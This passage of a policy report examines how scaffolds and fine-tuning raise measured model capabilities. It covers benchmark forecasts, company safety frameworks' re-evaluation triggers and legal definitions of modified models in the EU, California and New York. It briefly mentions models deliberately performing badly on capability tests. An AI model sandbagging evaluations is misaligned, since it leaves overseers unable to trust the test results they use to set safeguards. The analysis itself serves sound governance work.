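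### Forecasts with low and high elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, found a much bigger effect on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it. The best scaffolds for a popular test often include knowledge of what its tasks require, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and for writing tests. METR developed its agents without using its test tasks, which may partly explain why it gained only 8 points.

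Pimpale and colleagues used this difference to make two sets of forecasts. They first predicted a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models and choose the better one, from its release date. They then predicted its test score from the rating:

z = c × t + d

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × z + f)))

Here t is the release date, z the rating and y the share of tasks solved, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from existing models. The second formula gives an S-shaped curve, so the predicted score can't exceed 100%. The low forecast used only results from their own simple scaffold, and the high one added the best public results. For January 2026 they predicted:

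| Test | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench, on AI research engineering (experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

For SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was somewhat too high and the low forecast was far too low. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 using its own setup. On the benchmark's leaderboard, the same model scored 74.4% with the deliberately simple mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The gap was therefore under 7 points, while the forecasts had implied 33.

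The likely reason is that, as Pimpale and colleagues had warned, their method didn't account for models trained to reason at length before answering. Developers have since trained models extensively to reason and use tools, so the weights now contain some of what a good scaffold used to add.

A small margin may still not be enough for every task. In Starace's 2026 comparison, the choice of scaffold changed one strong model's score by 28 points, or by 14 if runs ended by a software fault count as wrong answers. Starace concludes that the gap won't necessarily shrink as models improve. The forecast of when agents would match experts on RE-Bench was also too uncertain to help a developer choose a margin, since its 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

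The uncertainty is greatest for published weights. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a developer probably can't imitate everything the machine-learning research community might do with a model, but it can forecast improvements and then monitor them by trying new methods on a fixed version of the model.

### When developers test again

To illustrate how the different rules work, suppose model R took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A company, M, downloads the published weights and fine-tunes them on biology data with 2 × 10²⁴ operations (1% of the original compute). R's score on a test of skills needed to make biological weapons rises from 20% to 75%, well past the level that R's developer considers dangerous. The developer could also have made this version itself.

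Early company policies set fixed intervals for evaluations. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. *Effective compute* accounts for better algorithms as well as more operations. If a new model performs as well as an older one would have with four times the compute, its effective compute is four times as high.

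The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, measured on tests in risky areas, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. A company officer could also order one at any time. The six-month rule covered existing models too, so R could need new tests even if nobody had changed its weights. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good measure of how much these methods had improved. Its earlier policy had set the interval at three months, which the company extended to avoid rushed elicitation.

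It is unclear how this policy would have treated the 1% fine-tune if R's own developer had made it. Effective compute depends on performance, so a fine-tune that used little compute could count as a fourfold increase. But Anthropic planned to track effective compute during the original training and left later improvements to the six-month rule. Unless the officer stepped in, the full assessment could have come months after the fine-tuning.

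Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and does not use a compute multiple as a trigger. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days if the model poses significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research.

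The table compares this with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Framework | What triggers a new evaluation or analysis | Which additions to test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of better methods | Scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, on a model without safety training |
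| Anthropic, July 2026 | A significantly more capable public model, or significantly greater risk from an internal one | No fixed list in the main text |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, an update with an unexpectedly large gain, or a major change in deployment, such as releasing weights | The best available scaffolds, on a version that rarely refuses |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Suitable scaffolds and other additions that people are likely to use |

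If R's developer made the fine-tuned version, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules would both require a new evaluation, because the gain is large. Under Anthropic's current rule, the new version might not need a separate analysis if the company has already published one for a stronger model that scores 80% on the same test. Skipping the separate analysis is reasonable if both models have similar safeguards, but not if the stronger model runs behind filters and the fine-tuned R is available for download.

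Anthropic avoids the chain problem by comparing each release with models it has analysed, not just with the previous release. Small improvements therefore add up until they trigger an analysis.

These policies bind only the companies that adopted them, so they require nothing of M when M makes the change. Testing before R's release is therefore the developer's last real chance to account for M's version. OpenAI's framework explicitly treats the release of weights as a reason to evaluate again. Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise allowed for the possibility that, in the months after testing, someone would steal a model or modify it through one of the company's own fine-tuning products.

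### What counts as a new model in law

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a law also has to specify whose model it is after someone other than the original developer changes it.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, including risk assessments for the most powerful models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says that a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

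For R, one third is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. M used about 3% of that, so it doesn't become a provider by this test, even though it greatly changed R's capabilities. The compute test therefore gives a different result from the principle behind it. The test is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that M is a provider, but M would have had little reason to expect this.

If M can't find out or estimate R's training compute, the limit for a model with systemic risk is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This is 20 times lower than the limit based on R's real compute, and M's fine-tuning would use 60% of this lower limit. M's obligations can therefore depend on what R's developer has disclosed.

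If R's developer did the same fine-tuning, the guidelines would treat the result as a later stage of the same model, and the developer's existing duties would cover it. So whether a change can produce a new model depends partly on who makes it, which would not be true under a criterion based only on weights, behaviour or descent. Considering who made the change is reasonable for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't show whether old test results still apply.

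SB 1047, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to classifying models by common descent. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill would have required developers to prepare safety protocols before training, assess risks before release, and undergo outside audits. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, and their *derivatives*. A derivative could be an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning above that limit, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model with its own developer.

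M's version and R in a tool loop would both have been derivatives of R. R's developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, so somebody would have been responsible for the dangerous version. One objection is that R's developer may never have heard of M and can't control what M does with the weights. A developer worried about this might not publish the weights.

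The bill's limit was fixed at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whereas the EU's depends on the compute used in the original training. The bill's limit is 15% of R's original compute, but only 1% for a model that took 3 × 10²⁷ operations, so even a comparatively small fine-tune of that larger model could have produced a new covered model.

California's current law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It has fewer requirements than SB 1047, and ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that it dropped the annual audits and the shutdown requirement. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Developers have to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

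Including R's original training, M's version took 2.02 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to count as a frontier model. But M is a frontier developer only if it used the minimum compute for a frontier model itself, and it used about 2% of that. R's developer hasn't released M's version, so nobody has to publish a report on it.

If R's developer had made and released this version, it would have to decide whether the change was substantial. SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for this. Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million choose their own criterion and must explain it in their published frameworks before applying it. When Anthropic described how it would comply with SB 53, it said it had earlier proposed a similar rule for federal law, under which developers would update a model's system card after a substantial modification.

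The law's definition of catastrophic risk affects how it treats scaffolds. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the definition excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Swapping in a weaker model, as with R's tool loop, would be a natural way to test whether the model materially contributed. The law also counts unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. M had permission to modify R, so this provision wouldn't apply to M, but it would apply to a thief who did the same fine-tuning with the same result.

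**New York.** The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, even though the two share no weights, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. The distillation clause wouldn't have applied to M, which was made by training R's own weights on biology data. But it shows that lawmakers can extend responsibility to cover a model that learned a dangerous ability by copying another model's answers.

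### AlienChat and the separation of system from model

Courts also have to decide whether a model or the system around it caused a harmful output. Sun and colleagues, who define a system as a model plus the components that connect it to users, describe a Chinese case about the chat application AlienChat. A court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the underlying model, because it found that the system-level components had elicited the obscene output.

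The court had to decide who was responsible for bringing out the model's ability to write such text, an ability it may have had all along. An evaluator who tested the model inside AlienChat would have learned something true about what its weights could produce.

The reasoning is harder to apply to M. If M had only written a system prompt that got R to help with weapons, the case would resemble AlienChat. But M changed the weights, so the harmful part is in the model by Sun and colleagues' definition. A court could still hold M responsible because M made that version, but it would need to distinguish M's model from R, not just a system from a model.

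In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then allowed it back after OpenAI gave users more information. Sun and colleagues point out that these remedies applied to the service, although the data may already have been in the model's weights. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ. A company can thus use the boundary between a model and the rest of the system in its own defence, so regulators have reason to set that boundary before a dispute begins.

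### Compute thresholds or capability triggers?

The main argument for compute thresholds is that they are predictable. Before it starts fine-tuning, M can calculate how many operations it will take, and a lawyer can compare that number with the limit. Nobody has to test the model for dangerous biological capabilities, and the model can't change the result by deliberately performing badly. Thresholds also exempt most people who fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, few of whom could run a serious evaluation of biological risk.

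Compute is a reasonable guide when developers train models from the start, because more compute tends to improve performance on many kinds of task at once and few organisations can afford the largest training runs. But according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, Anthropic warned that SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations might miss some powerful models, though it called the threshold "an acceptable starting point".

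Compute is a much worse guide to how much a modification changes a model. Davidson and colleagues found that cheap additions can match the effect of several times the original training compute, and they warn that rules aimed at large training runs would miss these additions. A scaffold uses no training compute. A compute threshold can also catch harmless changes. A company that used 40% of R's original compute to teach it more languages would become a provider under the EU test, while M would not.

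Small modifications can add up. Suppose four companies modify R one after another, each using 30% of the compute of R's original training. None of them crosses the one-third limit, but together they use 120% of the original compute. A rule could count the total compute added since the last full evaluation, though the companies would then have to pass on accurate records.

Capability triggers are based on the capability gained, which is what makes a modification dangerous. Under such a rule, M's version would need a new evaluation because its score rose from 20% to 75%, regardless of what the fine-tuning cost. The language company might need only a short check. A capability trigger can also apply when the weights haven't changed, for example when someone publishes a much better scaffold.

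The trigger works only if somebody measures the capability. If M never tests its model for biological risk, it won't know whether the model has crossed a threshold. If M does test, the result depends on the scaffold, the prompts and how hard M tries to draw out the capability. A company that wants to avoid further duties has a reason not to try very hard. Phrases such as "significantly more capable" also leave room for disagreement, and on a small test an apparent gain of several points could easily be chance.

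The two approaches can work together if they serve different purposes. Anthropic's 2025 policy used routine, automated tests to decide whether a model needed a full assessment. A law could similarly require anyone who fine-tuned a model above a certain size on data from a dangerous field to run a short standard test, however little compute the fine-tuning took. A large increase in the score would then require a full evaluation. M would need the short test because R is a very large model and the new data concerned biology, and the rise to 75% would then require the full evaluation. The language company would be exempt from the short test, but it might still have to document the new version because it used so much compute.

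This wouldn't account for additions that appear later. M could pass the short test in January, and someone else could publish a scaffold in June that makes the same weights dangerous. Anthropic's six-month rule dealt with this by giving test results an expiry date. The developer of a closed model can repeat the tests and tighten its safeguards if necessary. With published weights, regulators and other developers would mainly use repeated tests to learn what people can now do with R, and the original decision to release it would still depend on the margin its developer left.
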